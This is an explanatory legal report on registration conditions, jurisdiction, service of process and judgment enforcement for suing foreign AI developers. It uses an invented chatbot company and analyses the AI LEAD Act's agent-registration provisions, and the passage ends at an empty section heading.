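# Registration conditions that make foreign AI developers answerable in local courts

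## The legal steps in suing a foreign AI developer

A registration condition requires a developer to register in a place and accept stated duties before offering its AI system there. A legislature might require the developer to name a local person who will receive court papers, agree that local courts may hear claims against it, or carry insurance for the harm its system does. Such rules respond to the fact that a company can sell an AI system to people in a country where it has no office, staff or bank account. Someone injured by the system there may have a good claim but no practical way to pursue it.

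Suing foreign companies was difficult before AI. In *Improving Access to Justice When Imported Products Cause Harm*, the injury lawyer Gowen (2009) told a US Senate hearing on imported goods about clients who had sued the foreign makers of tires, bicycles and exercise devices. Some clients could never identify the maker. Others faced slow delivery of the court papers, then a dispute over whether the court had power over the maker, and sometimes won against a company that did not pay. People injured by imported goods can often sue the importer or shop instead, but an AI developer can operate without either because its users reach it through a browser.

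To recover money from a foreign developer that resists, an injured person needs a court with power over the developer, valid delivery of the court papers, a law that gives them a claim, and assets to collect from. A claimant who lacks any one of these usually goes unpaid.

### Company L

Company L, an invented example, has its headquarters abroad and no office in the place where it is sued, which could be a US state or a whole country. It offers a companion chatbot, which plays a friend or romantic partner, to 400,000 local users and earns $30 million a year from them, or $75 a user. An injured resident sues it for $12 million. That is 40 percent of a year's local revenue, enough to make Company L contest every step but presumably not enough to make it give up the market.

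### A court with power over the developer

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. Whether the local court has it determines whether the court's judgment binds Company L. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Personal Jurisdiction* describes two types in US courts, one broader than the other.

Specific jurisdiction covers only claims connected with what the defendant did in the court's territory or aimed at it. The resident would rely on it, because the injury came from a chatbot that Company L sells to people there. A user in a third country who was hurt by the same chatbot at home could not rely on it in the resident's court.

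General jurisdiction covers any claim against the defendant, wherever it arose. For example, if an American chatbot company has its headquarters in a US state, that state's courts could hear a claim against it from a user on another continent. A company normally faces general jurisdiction only where it was formed or has its main place of business, so Company L would not ordinarily face it in the resident's court.

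A defendant can also give a court power it would otherwise lack by consenting to suit. Consent is an agreement, either express or inferred from an act such as registering, that the court may hear claims against the developer. Company L would consent expressly if it signed a form accepting the local courts before launching its chatbot. A contract can also accept the local courts or send disputes elsewhere, and a developer's terms of service may well send every dispute to the courts of its own country.

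Company L's 400,000 users may be enough for specific jurisdiction under existing law, even without registration. But the resident would first have to win that argument, and Gowen's cases give an idea of how much litigation that can take, apart from any dispute over whether the product was safe. An Argentine tire maker was sued in Maryland after a tire exploded and shattered a mechanic's arm. It admitted that it had shipped 8,684 tires through the port of Baltimore and received $194,204 for them, but asked the court to dismiss the case because it had not made tires specifically for Maryland. A Chinese tire maker, sued over a death in Pennsylvania, went to an appeal court to avoid disclosing how much contact it had with the state, which the other side needed to know to answer its objection to jurisdiction.

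### Valid delivery of the court papers

Service of process is the formal delivery of court papers. It asserts the court's authority over the defendant and gives the defendant notice of the lawsuit, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Service of Process* explains. An email to Company L's support address might well give notice, but it probably would not count as service.

Court papers for a defendant abroad often have to go through governments. The main route is the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which each member country names an authority to receive foreign court papers and deliver them under its own law. Gowen needed about three months to serve a large company in Buenos Aires this way. Service in China takes around six months, according to *China*, a guidance page from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), the body behind the treaty. For China, the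 claimant must also supply the papers in Chinese and may not send them by post. Where no treaty applies, the claimant may be able to have the papers delivered in person or by mail, if the other country's law does not forbid it. Another option is a letter rogatory, a formal request from one country's court to another's. It usually goes through diplomats and can take a year or more, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Preparation of Letters Rogatory*.

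This process is shorter if the developer has named an agent for service, a local person or firm that receives court papers on its behalf. If Company L names a local law firm, the resident's lawyer can deliver the complaint there in an afternoon. The treaty does not apply because the delivery is complete without sending anything abroad.

A foreign developer often has one person to accept lawsuits and another, a local representative, to deal with regulators. The representative need not have authority to accept a private person's lawsuit, so a resident who hands the complaint to Company L's representative may fail to serve Company L.

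### A law that gives a claim

Even if the court has full power over Company L and the papers were properly delivered, the resident must still show that Company L broke a legal duty and so caused the injury. Claims now before American courts rely on both old and new law. In December 2026 a California mother sued Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of the companion chatbot PolyBuzz, over sexual conversations the chatbot allegedly had with a nine-year-old. Barmann (2026), in *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured*, reported that the suit alleges negligence, product liability and a breach of the state's new chatbot law.

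The outcome of such claims is uncertain. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records published by an app maker, found that as of October 25, 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Some of the most prominent cases settled, leaving the question of liability undecided.

Legislatures can strengthen the claim. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would let individuals sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Its definition of harm includes mental anguish, which matters for a companion chatbot because the injury may leave no physical trace. The bill would also void contract terms that waive these rights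 or block access to a forum, so Company L could not use its terms of service to bar the resident from the local court.

### Assets to collect from

If Company L does not willingly pay the $12 million judgment, the resident must find property that local officials can seize or money owed to the company locally that a court can redirect to the resident. Without a local office, Company L may have no local assets except payments it is due, such as subscription fees that an app store has collected but not yet passed on. Gowen described a Chinese fireworks maker that ignored a $4 million American judgment and claimed a foreign government's immunity because the Chinese state partly owned its parent company.

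Otherwise the resident has to ask a court in Company L's home country to recognize the judgment, meaning to accept it so that it can be enforced. That court will generally check, among other things, whether the first court had jurisdiction and whether the defendant had proper notice, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Enforcement of Judgments*. A shortcut taken at the start of the lawsuit can therefore leave the resident unable to collect the money. The department suggests consulting a lawyer in the defendant's country before filing the complaint.

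A judgment may also go unpaid because the developer, whether foreign or local, has run out of money. Character.AI, an American chatbot company, has a case under Chapter 11, the US procedure for reorganizing a business that cannot meet its debts. Moen covers this case alongside the injury suits.

Claimants who cannot reach the manufacturer tend to sue someone closer. The law professor Teitz (2009), at the same Senate hearing as Gowen, observed that injured consumers often sue the American retailer, who may then have trouble recovering from the manufacturer. Under the AI LEAD Act, the deployer, meaning a person or business that uses or operates the AI system, could similarly be liable in the developer's place if the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The rule would help a patient whose hospital had bought a foreign diagnostic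 system. It would do little for the resident, because Company L deals with its users directly and they are the only local deployers.

### Registration, and the word "foreign"

Registration means filing a company's details with a public office as a condition of doing business. Company L would register by filing its legal name, home address and the name of its local agent before it opened the chatbot to residents.

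American states have long had a similar requirement for ordinary companies. All fifty require a company formed elsewhere to register and appoint an agent for service if it does business in the state. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the company pays $80 and files proof that it exists, with a sworn translation if the proof is in another language. It must also give its agent's name and address, state its assets and liabilities, and describe the business it proposes to do.

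Company L would probably never have to file any of this in Delaware. The duty applies to companies that do business through branch offices, agents or representatives located in the state, and Company L has none. The statute also exempts companies whose operations there are wholly interstate, as well as mail-order sellers that accept orders outside the state and ship goods in. A chatbot that runs on servers abroad looks much like a mail-order business. So a legislature that wants to reach Company L has to attach the duty to offering the AI system to residents rather than rely on the general company law.

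In American company law, a foreign corporation is one formed in another state or another country, as Cooley GO's *Foreign Corporation* notes. A chatbot company formed in California is therefore foreign in Delaware, just as one formed in Singapore is. "Out-of-state" is a clearer term for the California company, because in everyday speech a foreign company is one from another country.

The leading American dispute over consent by registration, the rule that a company agrees to general jurisdiction by registering to do business in a place, involved a railroad. Registration laws put railroads from other states and software companies from other countries in the same category, so court decisions about the railroad's consent bear directly on a foreign AI developer's. A state AI law that borrows the phrase "foreign corporation" will also cover developers from the other 49 states, perhaps unintentionally.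 The AI LEAD Act uses "foreign developer" instead but does not define the term.

### Which steps a registration condition can help with

Registration is most certain to help with delivering court papers. A developer that has named an agent cannot use the treaty's timetable to delay delivery. A public register also lets people look up who made a product, and some of Gowen's clients failed because they could not find that out. In one case a retailer had bought 1,985,000 exercise devices from seven distributors, but nobody could name the Chinese factory that made them. A resident hurt by an app that runs on another company's AI model could likewise be unable to identify the model's developer.

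Whether the court has power over the developer depends on what the registration condition requires. If it only requires Company L to name an agent, the resident knows where to serve the papers, but Company L can accept them and still argue that the court has no power over it. To prevent that argument, the condition must also require Company L to consent to being sued in the local courts, within whatever limits the constitution sets.

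A registration condition does not by itself give a resident a legal claim. Registration does not prove that a chatbot was defective or that it caused an injury, and if local law gives the resident no right to damages, the resident will lose even though Company L has an agent to receive the court papers.

Appointing a local agent and consenting to be sued do not bring any of Company L's assets into the jurisdiction, though they do make it harder for a court in its home country to refuse recognition of a judgment for want of notice or jurisdiction. A legislature that wants more assurance of payment must separately require insurance or a deposit, or make payment of judgments a condition of staying in the market. The last option gives Company L an incentive to pay that depends on its profit in the market rather than its revenue. If only a fifth of its $30 million in annual revenue there is profit,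 leaving would cost it $6 million a year, so paying a $12 million judgment makes sense only if it expects to stay for more than two years.

Some past proposals would require more of foreign companies than others. The AI LEAD Act would require only an agent. A foreign developer would file the agent's name, address and written acceptance with the US Attorney General, who would keep a public registry and could ask a court to stop an unregistered developer from deploying its system. The Foreign Manufacturers Legal Accountability Act, an earlier bill about imported goods that never became law, would have required both an agent and consent to jurisdiction, according to Crowell & Moring's *Congress Seeks To Pass Legislation Easing Restraints on Suits Against Foreign Manufacturers*. Gowen proposed an import license that would also require product liability insurance. A company that failed to pay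 an American judgment would lose the license until it paid. Only Gowen's proposal would have given the resident in Company L's case something to collect from.

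## Checking what courts can already reach without registration

Company L would probably lose if it argued that an American court had no jurisdiction over it. Courts in the United States, Canada and India have recently accepted jurisdiction over online companies based elsewhere, including OpenAI and the Chinese AI developer MiniMax. A registration condition that only repeated those rulings would add paperwork for developers and do very little for claimants. A drafter therefore needs to know how far the existing rules reach, how long they take to work and which developers they miss.

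### The American test for specific jurisdiction

Before taking specific jurisdiction over an outside defendant, a US court usually asks whether the defendant deliberately acted in the state or directed activity at it, such as by selling or advertising there, and whether the claim arises out of or relates to that activity. If both are true, the court asks whether it would be unreasonable to make the defendant come there, considering the distance, the state's interest in the dispute and the claimant's interest in a nearby court.

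In Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court (2021), the Supreme Court considered how a claim must be connected to a company's activity in the state. A Montana resident had died there in a crash while driving a Ford Explorer. Ford had built the car in Kentucky and sold it in Washington State, and later resales brought it to Montana. Ford argued that a Montana court could hear the claim only if something Ford did in Montana had caused it. The Court rejected that argument without dissent. It found the connection sufficient because Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same model in Montana, and the claim concerned a resident's death in the state.

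The ruling would help a resident who opened an account with Company L while living in another state and then moved. Company L could point out that the subscription began elsewhere, but it sells the same chatbot to 400,000 people in the resident's new state. A much smaller developer would have a better argument, because the Court treated continuous business differently from isolated sales. The Court expressly did not consider internet transactions.

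A state court also needs a long-arm statute, which authorizes it to reach defendants outside the state. California's goes as far as the Constitution allows, while New York's lists the acts that bring a defendant within reach. A legislature with a narrow list can widen it by adding a sentence, which takes less work than setting up a register.

### Online services after Briskin

In April 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, applied the test in Briskin v. Shopify. Shopify is a Canadian company that processes payments for online shops. A Californian who had bought something from one of those shops on an iPhone alleged that Shopify had secretly collected personal data through the phone. A trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and three appeal judges agreed. The court then reheard it en banc, meaning before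 a larger group of its judges who can overrule its earlier decisions.

Bloomberg Law reports that the larger group of Ninth Circuit judges answered yes to each question in the test: Shopify had aimed its conduct at California, the claims arose from that conduct, and it was fair to make Shopify defend itself there. Sheppard Mullin's *Ninth Circuit En Banc Reverses Panel Decision* reports that the decision rested solely on Shopify's taking, keeping and selling the data of consumers it knew were in California.

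Shopify had argued that it operates nationwide and did nothing special in California. Earlier Ninth Circuit cases supported this argument because they required differential targeting, meaning that the defendant had to treat the state differently from other places. *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (Goldman, 2025) explains that the court overruled those cases, reasoning that the requirement had the "perverse effect" of letting a company direct its business at every state without having to answer for it in any. Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Substantially Expands Personal Jurisdiction Over E-Commerce Businesses* (2025) describes the decision as a departure from long-established precedent. Within a month, federal courts were recognizing how broad it appeared to be, according to an analysis on Mondaq (2025), a site that republishes law firms' commentary.

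Almost any chatbot company collects data from users whose location it knows, so under Briskin a California court can hear privacy claims against most of them. A claim that a chatbot's replies drove someone to self-harm is a little different because the alleged wrong is in the product, not the data collection. The claimant would need to combine Briskin with Ford and argue that the company aimed its service at Californians and that the injury relates to that service. It would be surprising if a court rejected that argument in a case against Company L, but the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide the question.

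Federal courts in the rest of the country do not have to follow Briskin. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, decided in Johnson v. TheHuffingtonPost.com (2021) that a Texan could not sue the news site there for libel. Texans could read the site, buy its merchandise and see advertisements on it, but the story had nothing to do with Texas.

Even a claimant who wins on jurisdiction loses time. Briskin's appeal began in 2022 and ended in April 2025, and winning it only allowed the case to go ahead. In *Cadence v. Yunjing* (2026), a dispute over chip-design software, the judge refused to dismiss the case only after the parties had submitted evidence on jurisdiction and argued the motion in court. By then the file had at least 88 entries.

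### Foreign defendants with no home state

A foreign developer may spread its American business so thinly that no single state has a strong connection with it. In that situation, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 4(k)(2), which IP Update calls the national long-arm statute, lets a federal court count the defendant's contacts with the United States as a whole. The rule applies if the claimant has properly served the defendant, the claim arises under federal law, no state's courts could hear it, and the Constitution allows the federal court to hear it.

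Proving that none of the fifty states has jurisdiction would be hard, so many courts put the burden on the defendant. When the technology company Bandspeed sued the chipmaker Realtek, the court held that Realtek could not escape the rule simply by naming another state. Winston & Strawn explain that Realtek had to identify a place where Bandspeed could actually have sued, and failed to do so.

Courts have now used national contacts against an AI developer. In September 2025 Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios sued MiniMax in a California federal court over Hailuo AI, which makes images and short videos from text. They alleged that MiniMax had trained the system on their characters and that the system reproduced those characters for users. The defendants included a Shanghai company that does business as MiniMax and a Singapore company called Nanonoble. They objected that US courts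 had no jurisdiction over them, and MiniMax argued that it operates mainly in China, according to TechStory.

Judge Stanley Blumenfeld rejected the objection on May 22, 2026, about eight months after the studios sued. No state's courts had general jurisdiction over the defendants, so the studios had to show contacts with the whole country. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that an application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark was enough at this stage. According to TechStory, the judge also saw evidence that MiniMax offered the Hailuo app in the United States. The studios' claims also survived, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026), so the case can move on to infringement.

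A trademark application helps a claimant prove a developer's local contact because it is public and deliberate. If the developer never files one, the claimant must prove contact through sales, advertising or user numbers, information that the developer has and the claimant lacks.

Rule 4(k)(2) would not help the resident suing Company L for negligence and breach of a state chatbot law, because those claims do not arise under federal law. State-law claims like these can fail for lack of jurisdiction, as one did in J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro (2011). A British company had sold metal-cutting machines to American buyers through a distributor, and one of the machines injured a worker in New Jersey. The company had plainly wanted American customers, but the Supreme Court held that it had not aimed its business at New Jersey, so the New Jersey courts could not hear the claim. The AI LEAD Act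 would create a federal claim, so Rule 4(k)(2) could apply. Congress may be able to extend federal courts' jurisdiction further after Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization (2025), which loosened the constitutional limits on it.

### OpenAI's objections in Ontario and Delhi

The longest fight over jurisdiction in an AI case is in Ontario, Canada, where the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail, the CBC and other news publishers sued OpenAI in November 2024 for copying their articles to train its models and for breaking their websites' terms of use. OpenAI replied that it was not located in Ontario and did no business there, and that the training and the collection of web pages had happened elsewhere, according to The Canadian Press' *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025). It also argued that an American court was the better place for the dispute.

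An Ontario court may presume that it has jurisdiction if it finds one of several connections with the province, such as the defendant carrying on business there, committing the wrong there, or making a contract there that bears on the dispute. The defendant can then try to show that the connection is too weak. Lenczner Slaght's *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), written by lawyers for the publishers suing OpenAI, lists the points Justice Jessica Kimmel relied on in November 2025: OpenAI's software gathered data from Canadian websites, and the company advertised to Ontario customers, signed contracts with them and improved its models with their prompts. The publishers only had to show a good arguable case on these points, not prove them.

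OpenAI had warned of a clash if American courts found such training lawful and a Canadian court did not. Barrie 360 quotes the judge as replying that similar claims under two countries' laws are no reason to block one of them.

Sookman (2025), a Canadian technology lawyer, explains that Kimmel kept six OpenAI companies in the case and dropped four. An Ontario claimant must generally establish jurisdiction over each company in a corporate group separately. Sookman also thought the ruling was vulnerable on appeal. Kimmel found that OpenAI carried on business in Ontario based on online activity alone, but did not discuss two Supreme Court of Canada decisions that Sookman reads as requiring a physical presence.

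OpenAI's objection to jurisdiction failed, and the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal on November 13, 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). By then, the case had run for almost two years without a judge considering whether OpenAI infringed anyone's copyright. Part of that time went to side issues. In August 2025, for instance, the court had to decide which confidential material in the jurisdiction dispute to keep from the public, as Deeth Williams Wall reported.

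OpenAI raised the same objection in India, where the news agency ANI sued it in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, also over training. OpenAI argued that its servers were in the United States. The court heard this objection together with ANI's request for a temporary ban, rather than deciding jurisdiction first. LawChakra says the hearings lasted more than a year. The court ruled on everything on July 24, 2026.

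AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) gives the court's reasons for finding that it had jurisdiction. Indian copyright law lets an owner sue where it has its business, and ANI's registered office is in Delhi. OpenAI also marketed ChatGPT to users there and generated the disputed answers for them. The court regarded storage on an American server as only the last step in a chain of acts that began with access to ANI's work from India. It reasoned that infringers could otherwise escape Indian law by choosing where to put their servers. Both independent court-appointed advisers agreed that the court had jurisdiction, according to Mondaq.

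The court agreed with ANI that it had jurisdiction, but it refused the temporary ban and thought OpenAI's training was probably fair dealing, an exception to copyright. These findings are provisional. A trial is still to come, and Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, expects an appeal.

The two cases began in the same month. ANI had at least a provisional view of its whole claim after 20 months, while the Canadian publishers waited about 24 months to learn that they could proceed. A legislature can narrow that gap without a register by requiring courts to hear objections to jurisdiction alongside the merits or by limiting appeals before trial.

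Jurisdiction over a developer does not make local law apply to everything it did. On November 24, 2026, eleven days after OpenAI lost its Ontario appeal, Canada's Federal Court struck out a class action by four authors against Meta. It did so because Meta had copied the books and trained its Llama models in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), a news item from a company that sells writing software. Kimmel had left the same question open in the OpenAI case. A registration condition would not have saved the claim against Meta, because the authors needed a copyright statute that covered training abroad.

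Having a local claimant is also not always enough to give local courts jurisdiction over a foreign company. In Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo (2025), a Canadian hurt in a gondola accident in Venice tried to sue foreign companies in Ontario. In its *Judgment on appeal* (2025), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Ontario's courts had no jurisdiction.

### Serving a developer in China

The Hague Service Convention allows court papers to be served in several ways, but a member country can refuse some of them, and China has refused the quick ones. Foreign claimants cannot serve papers in China by post, hire someone to deliver them, or send them directly to a Chinese court officer. They must go through the Ministry of Justice.

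The claimant's side sends the ministry a standard form with the translated papers. The ministry checks the request and passes it to the Supreme People's Court, which sends it to a court near the defendant. A local court officer delivers the papers, and a certificate comes back by the same path. China may refuse a request only if it judges that compliance would infringe its sovereignty or security, not merely because Chinese law would not allow such a lawsuit.

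Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* reports that specialists in China and Singapore told the studios suing MiniMax to expect service to take eight to 24 months, much longer than the HCCH's estimate of six. On December 19, 2025, Judge Blumenfeld threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since the studios filed it, and gave them ten days to explain. They answered that courts do not enforce the 90-day deadline against claimants serving foreign defendants, because those claimants often cannot control the timing. The studios had a motive to stress the worst case, and service did not take 24 months, since both companies had filed objections by the time of the May ruling. But a claimant without the studios' lawyers might have missed the judge's ten-day deadline.

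To speed up service, claimants have asked US federal judges to order it by other means, such as email, which judges can do unless an international agreement prohibits it. Judges have disagreed over whether the Hague Service Convention prohibits emailing defendants in China, so a later court may set aside a judgment obtained after email service. The Convention does not apply if the claimant cannot find the defendant's address, but courts expect a real search first.

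Countries may allow their judges to decide a case without a certificate of service if the claimant used a permitted route, at least six months have passed, and every reasonable effort to get a certificate from the ministry has failed. The United States and China have both accepted this rule, so a defendant in their courts cannot rely on a missing certificate to delay a case indefinitely.

### Consumers in the European Union

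EU law gives some claimants a right to sue at home that American claimants have to argue for. Under the Brussels I bis Regulation, the EU's main law on which courts hear civil disputes, consumers can sue a trader in the courts of the place where they live, even if the trader is based outside the EU. The consumer must have a contract with the trader, and the trader must do business in the consumer's country or direct its business there "by any means", which includes a website.

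In the joined cases Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof (2010), the EU's Court of Justice listed signs that a trader has directed its business at a country. They include using a language or currency other than the trader's own, giving telephone numbers with an international code, and paying a search engine to bring in customers from that country. Having a website that people in the country can open is not enough. Company L would easily meet the test if it sold subscriptions in French and in euros and advertised to people in France.

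A clause in Company L's terms of service that sent every dispute to its home courts would not bind the consumer, because the regulation generally accepts such an agreement only if the parties make it after the dispute has arisen. If the consumer won, every other EU country would have to enforce the judgment, so a French user could try to collect the award from subscription fees that an app store's Irish company owed to Company L.

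The rule protects only people who have a contract and made it for private purposes. Someone who accepts the terms of a free chatbot has probably made a contract. But someone who has never used the chatbot and is defamed by it has no contract, and a clinic or small business that subscribes to an AI system is not a consumer. When the developer is outside the EU, these claimants depend on the national law of each member state, because the regulation's rule for injuries outside a contract covers only defendants based in the EU. A consumer who qualifies still has to serve a Chinese developer through China's Ministry of Justice.

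### Where a registration condition would add something

Delay is the easiest gap to demonstrate, and it favours the developer. If Company L eventually owes $12 million, delaying payment for two years at 5 percent interest earns it about $1.2 million, less any interest the court adds. That may cover much of the cost of contesting jurisdiction. The injured resident has no such income while waiting and may settle for less or give up. An advance agreement to accept service and local jurisdiction would remove most of this delay.

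Even a claimant who is likely to win faces uncertainty, because the result can depend on which company in a group signed the contracts, whether it applied for a trademark, or which circuit the claimant lives in. The claimant learns the answer only after paying to litigate. A registration condition can reduce this uncertainty by stating which company must register and what it accepts by registering.

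Developers that do not target the place are harder to deal with. Suppose a developer abroad publishes its model for anyone to download, and a local business builds a tutoring app on it that gives a child dangerous advice. The developer has sold nothing locally and may not know that the app exists. The child's family could sue the local business, but Ford and Nicastro both suggest that an American state court would struggle to reach the developer. In Europe the family would have no contract with the developer. A duty to register before "offering" a system might not cover this developer, and a duty broad enough to cover it would apply to companies with almost no connection to the place. Such a developer is also among the least likely to register.

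None of these rules helps claimants collect a judgment, except through the EU's internal arrangement for enforcing judgments. The studios used trademark evidence to bring MiniMax into a California court, but a trademark application is not evidence that the company has money in the United States. A legislature worried mainly about developers like Company L, whose local users already give courts a good basis for jurisdiction, would probably help claimants more by securing payment than by widening jurisdiction.

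## Choosing what the developer must agree to

The lightest registration condition requires only the name and address of an agent for service. A stronger one also requires the developer to consent to being sued over claims that arise from offering its system locally. Consent to general jurisdiction goes further and lets anyone sue the developer there over any claim. The heaviest condition requires a local company that can itself be held liable for the harm, or a sum of money available to compensate for it.

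These conditions complement rather than replace one another. A deposit does not help a resident who cannot get a judgment to collect from it, and consent to suit helps much less if court papers take a year to reach the developer.

### What each condition fixes and costs

If Company L names an agent to receive court papers, the papers can be delivered, but the company can still dispute the court's jurisdiction. A commercial agent charges only a few hundred dollars a year, so a legislature can reasonably require small developers as well as large ones to name one.

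A developer that consents to being sued over local claims can no longer dispute jurisdiction over them. Company L would mainly lose the chance to delay a case, since its objection would probably fail anyway. A developer with a few hundred local users gives up more, because its objection might have succeeded. A legislature can avoid this by requiring consent only from developers with more than a certain number of local users.

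OpenAI argued in Ontario that an American court was the better place for the publishers' case. A developer that has agreed to a court's jurisdiction can often still make that argument, so the registration condition has to rule it out separately.

Consent to general jurisdiction burdens the developer far more than the narrower consent and does little for local people. Suppose Company L has 10 million users worldwide, 400,000 of them local. The local users could already sue under the narrower consent, so general jurisdiction mainly adds the other 9.6 million, whose injuries have nothing to do with the place. It would help some residents, such as one who was hurt while living abroad. But the local courts would also have to hear the outsiders' cases, and other countries could demand the same consent from American developers. The US Supreme Court narrowly allowed Pennsylvania to require this consent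 from a railroad in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), but a legislature that mainly wants to protect its own residents has little reason to require it.

Only the last condition helps with payment. At 5 percent a year, a $12 million deposit would cost Company L $600,000 annually, or $1.50 for each local user. If a fifth of its revenue is profit, that is a tenth of its local profit. A developer with 4,000 local users at the same price has $300,000 in annual revenue, so the same deposit would cost it twice its revenue. Setting the deposit at 40 percent of local revenue would cut that developer's annual cost to $6,000, but the $120,000 deposited would cover only a hundredth of the resident's claim. Insurance suits small developers better because the insurer spreads rare large claims over many customers, if an insurer will sell the cover.

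Requiring a developer to set up a local company is a weak safeguard on its own, because a subsidiary does not normally owe its parent's debts and the parent can leave it with almost no money. A legislature that chooses this condition should also make the local company liable for harm the parent's system causes and require it to hold enough assets or insurance to pay.

### Title IV of the AI LEAD Act

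The best-known American proposal for AI developers, Title IV of the AI LEAD Act, is an agent-only rule. The Act is a liability bill that has been before the U.S. Senate since September 2025.

Section 401 applies before a foreign developer makes an AI system "available in the United States." The bill defines an AI system to include software that uses statistical models or fixed rules to make recommendations, and a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies one. It sets no minimum revenue or number of users. A student abroad who posts a film-recommendation program online would need an American agent. If one company owns a chatbot and another wrote its code, both may need an agent.

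The agent's written acceptance is an especially useful part of the developer's filing with the Attorney General because it stops a developer from listing a law firm that has never heard of the company. But the filing doesn't have to name the AI system, so a parent who knows only that a child used an app called PolyBuzz could not find its maker in the registry without first learning the maker's name.

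The bill also does not specify which lawsuits the agent must accept papers for. If the resident suing Company L brought a negligence claim in a state court, an agent whose written acceptance covered only claims under the AI LEAD Act could refuse the papers. A drafter can prevent this by prescribing wording for the acceptance that includes claims under state law.

The agent must be "a permanent resident of the United States." In immigration law that phrase means a noncitizen with the right to live in the country permanently, but Congress surely does not mean to exclude citizens. It is less clear whether a company can be the agent, which matters because most commercial agents are companies. A notice in the Federal Register describes the 1966 vehicle safety law as requiring a permanent resident, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's rules for foreign vehicle makers, *Service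 of Process on Foreign Manufacturers and Importers*, also accept a domestic corporation. The bill neither resolves the question nor gives the Attorney General express power to make rules that would. Adding "or a company formed in the United States" would resolve it.

If the agent or its contact details change, the developer has 15 days to tell the Attorney General. During that time, a claimant who relies on the registry may contact someone who no longer represents the developer. An agent could also resign without a successor. NHTSA's rules deal with that case by barring further imports until the manufacturer names a new agent.

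Section 402 bars a foreign developer that has not designated an agent from deploying any AI system in the country, while the duty in section 401 starts when the developer makes a system available. A developer that publishes a model for download has made it available, but it could argue that the people who run the model are the ones deploying it. Using the same verb in both sections would remove this argument.

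The only remedy is an injunction, a court order to stop, which the Attorney General may seek. There is no fine, and the section that lets individuals sue does not cover a failure to register. To get an injunction, the government must serve a foreign company that has no agent and persuade a court that it has jurisdiction, which the registration rule was supposed to make easy. The threat of punishment for ignoring the order may not worry the company much if it has no staff or property in the country.

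Section 403 requires the Attorney General to keep a public registry of the agents. Section 401's heading, "Foreign agent registration requirement," could be confused with the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That unrelated law requires people who do political work for foreign governments and other foreign interests to register, also with the Justice Department.

The bill sets no start date for registration. Its effective-date section covers only lawsuits, applying the act to those filed on or after the day it becomes law. Title IV would presumably take effect the same day, which would immediately put every foreign developer already on the American market in breach. A drafter should allow developers some months to register.

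Title IV requires developers to designate an agent but never mentions consent to suit. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, also describes the duty as one to designate an agent. Another part of the bill makes deployers liable where a developer "is not subject to the court's jurisdiction," so its drafters expected some developers to remain beyond the courts' reach.

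### What service on a local agent achieves

Even without consent, Title IV would save a good deal of time because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Volkswagenwerk Aktiengesellschaft v. Schlunk* (1988). Herwig Schlunk's parents died in a car accident in 1983, and he sued Volkswagen of America in an Illinois court, alleging that defects in their car had contributed to the deaths. Volkswagen of America answered that it had not designed or assembled the car. Schlunk then added its German parent company as a defendant and delivered the German company's copy of the complaint to Volkswagen of America.

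The parent objected that it could lawfully be served only under the Hague Service Convention. The Illinois courts disagreed. They held that the subsidiary was the parent's agent for service, even though the parent had never appointed it, because the parent owned all of the subsidiary, most of the subsidiary's directors sat on the parent's board, and the subsidiary was the exclusive importer of the parent's products.

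The Supreme Court affirmed. The Convention applies where there is "occasion to transmit" a court document for service abroad, but it does not define when that is. The Court held that this depends on the law of the place where the lawsuit is brought. If that law treats service as complete once a local agent has the papers, nobody has to send anything abroad as part of service, and the Convention does not apply. The subsidiary would certainly forward the complaint to Germany, but the Court regarded that as a private communication between the two companies.

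Justice Brennan and two colleagues agreed with the result but not the reasoning. Brennan warned that a country could now name a local agent for any foreign defendant, treat delivery to that agent as service, and leave the defendant unaware of the lawsuit. The majority answered that the Constitution still requires a method reasonably likely to inform the defendant. Title IV would easily meet this concern because the developer chooses the agent and the agent accepts in writing. Schlunk's case was harder because Volkswagen had refused to appoint its subsidiary as its agent.

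Delivery that satisfies an American court may not satisfy a foreign one. The West German government filed a brief supporting Volkswagen, and the Court noted that claimants who use the Convention voluntarily may find it easier to enforce their judgments abroad. The resident suing Company L could serve the agent on the first day to start the case and also send a second set of papers through the Convention, in case a court in Company L's home country later asks how the company received notice.

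The case also shows the limits of requiring a local company. Volkswagen had an American subsidiary with a registered agent in Illinois, but Schlunk still had to pursue the parent because the subsidiary denied making the car.

### Whether service also gives the court power

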